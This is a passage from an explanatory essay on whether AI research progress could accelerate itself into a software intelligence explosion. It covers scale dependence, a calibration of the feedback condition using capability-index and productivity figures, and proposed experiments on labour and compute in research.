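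They also give a reason why scale dependence might not stop an explosion. Developers expected their compute to keep growing, so they looked for methods that work well in large runs and had little reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed budget. Methods that needed far more compute than anyone had would have been impossible to test. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to improving small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. On this view, past gains depended on scale because of what researchers were looking for, and gains that don't depend on scale may also exist.

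The NanoGPT speedrun gives this argument some support, since its contestants found large gains at a small, fixed scale. But they borrowed many of their ideas from earlier research, and it is still unclear whether research under fixed compute could keep producing large gains for long.

### A first calibration

The simple feedback loop assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition that applies while people still do much of the work. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

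returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The middle one, the effect of capability on research effort, is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. They set returns to 1, with software progress and research effort both tripling each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which multiplying compute by e (2.72) adds about 6.5 points. If better methods raise capability the same way as extra compute, the last effect, of software on capability, is 6.5. The middle effect must then be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

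The actual figure since the launch of coding agents seems to be about 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating itself in this sense. But they think the effect of each point is growing, so an average over the period may understate the current value.

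The comparison between 15% and 9% depends heavily on the rate of software progress. The required effect would be 42% per point if software progress were 1.5-fold a year, but only 7% if it were 10-fold. The estimated 9% would be enough from about 7-fold a year, a rate well within the range of published estimates.

The 6.5 is also uncertain. It comes from a regression of the index on compute across models, and as in the Rosetta Stone study, this probably attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A lower value would raise the required effect above 15%. If methods depend on scale, the effect of better methods can differ from the effect of more compute, even if researchers measure the latter accurately.

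### What experiments can test

Training experiments can test how a method's gain changes with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models. Similar experiments with more compute would show how much of past software progress came from larger training runs.

The same experiments can't show how quickly researchers make discoveries. The 2025 recipe in Patel and Han's study would get the same score whether ten people or ten thousand had developed it. A training run doesn't measure the people, compute and years behind a method, which are what the values of λ and β describe.

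Learning how labour and compute each contribute to progress requires experiments on the research process itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that such experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because that would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

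METR has run an experiment similar to the version with agents, using the NanoGPT speedrun. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contestants needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

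Even a large randomised trial would mainly measure λ, the immediate benefit of more effort. The value of β depends on how much harder discoveries become after efficiency has improved many times over. A trial lasting a few months can't produce that much progress unless research has already accelerated enormously.
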